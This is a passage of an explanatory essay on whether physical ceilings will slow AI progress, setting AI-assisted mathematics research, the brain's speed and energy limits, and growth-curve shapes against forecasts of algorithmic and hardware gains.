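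The need for experiments is a good reason to expect slow progress in fields such as medicine. It is less of a constraint in mathematics, where a system can find and check new results entirely on a computer. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. AI research lies between medicine and mathematics because it needs experiments, but nearly all of them can run on chips.

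The essay's estimate of the ceiling is also hard to defend. A reader replied that human brains are unlikely to be the best possible thinking machines. Neurons fire at most around a hundred times a second, far more slowly than chips switch, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. The reader agreed that progress will follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above the human level.

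### Whether distant ceilings matter now

Sceptics can accept that the physical limits are many orders of magnitude away and still expect them to matter soon. Exponential growth would reach even Lloyd's bound within a few centuries, and growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling. Many of the technologies that AI depends on have little room left to improve. Large electric motors and generators, for example, are already more than 90% efficient. If progress needs improvements in many tools at once, the ones that can no longer improve could slow down the rest, however good the software becomes.

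How early a ceiling slows growth depends on the shape of the curve. On a logistic curve, a quantity at a thousandth of its ceiling grows only 0.1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, so a limit 25 factors of ten away has no noticeable effect today. But if the growth rate falls in proportion to the factors of ten that remain, a chip technology that has used up a quarter of them has already lost a quarter of its growth rate. The slower improvement in chip efficiency since 2000 fits the second pattern better, although it could also have other causes, such as rising research costs.

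A physical limit well above human level can still allow the growth in AI ability that people worry about. Aschenbrenner's forecast needs five factors of ten from algorithms, less than half as many as Forethought considers possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so New Carlisle's hardware uses as much power as roughly 50 million brains. If AI were as efficient as the brain, one existing data centre could support a far larger research workforce than any company has ever had, without new physics or more electricity. But the brain's efficiency does not show how much more capable than the best human researchers each member of that workforce could become.
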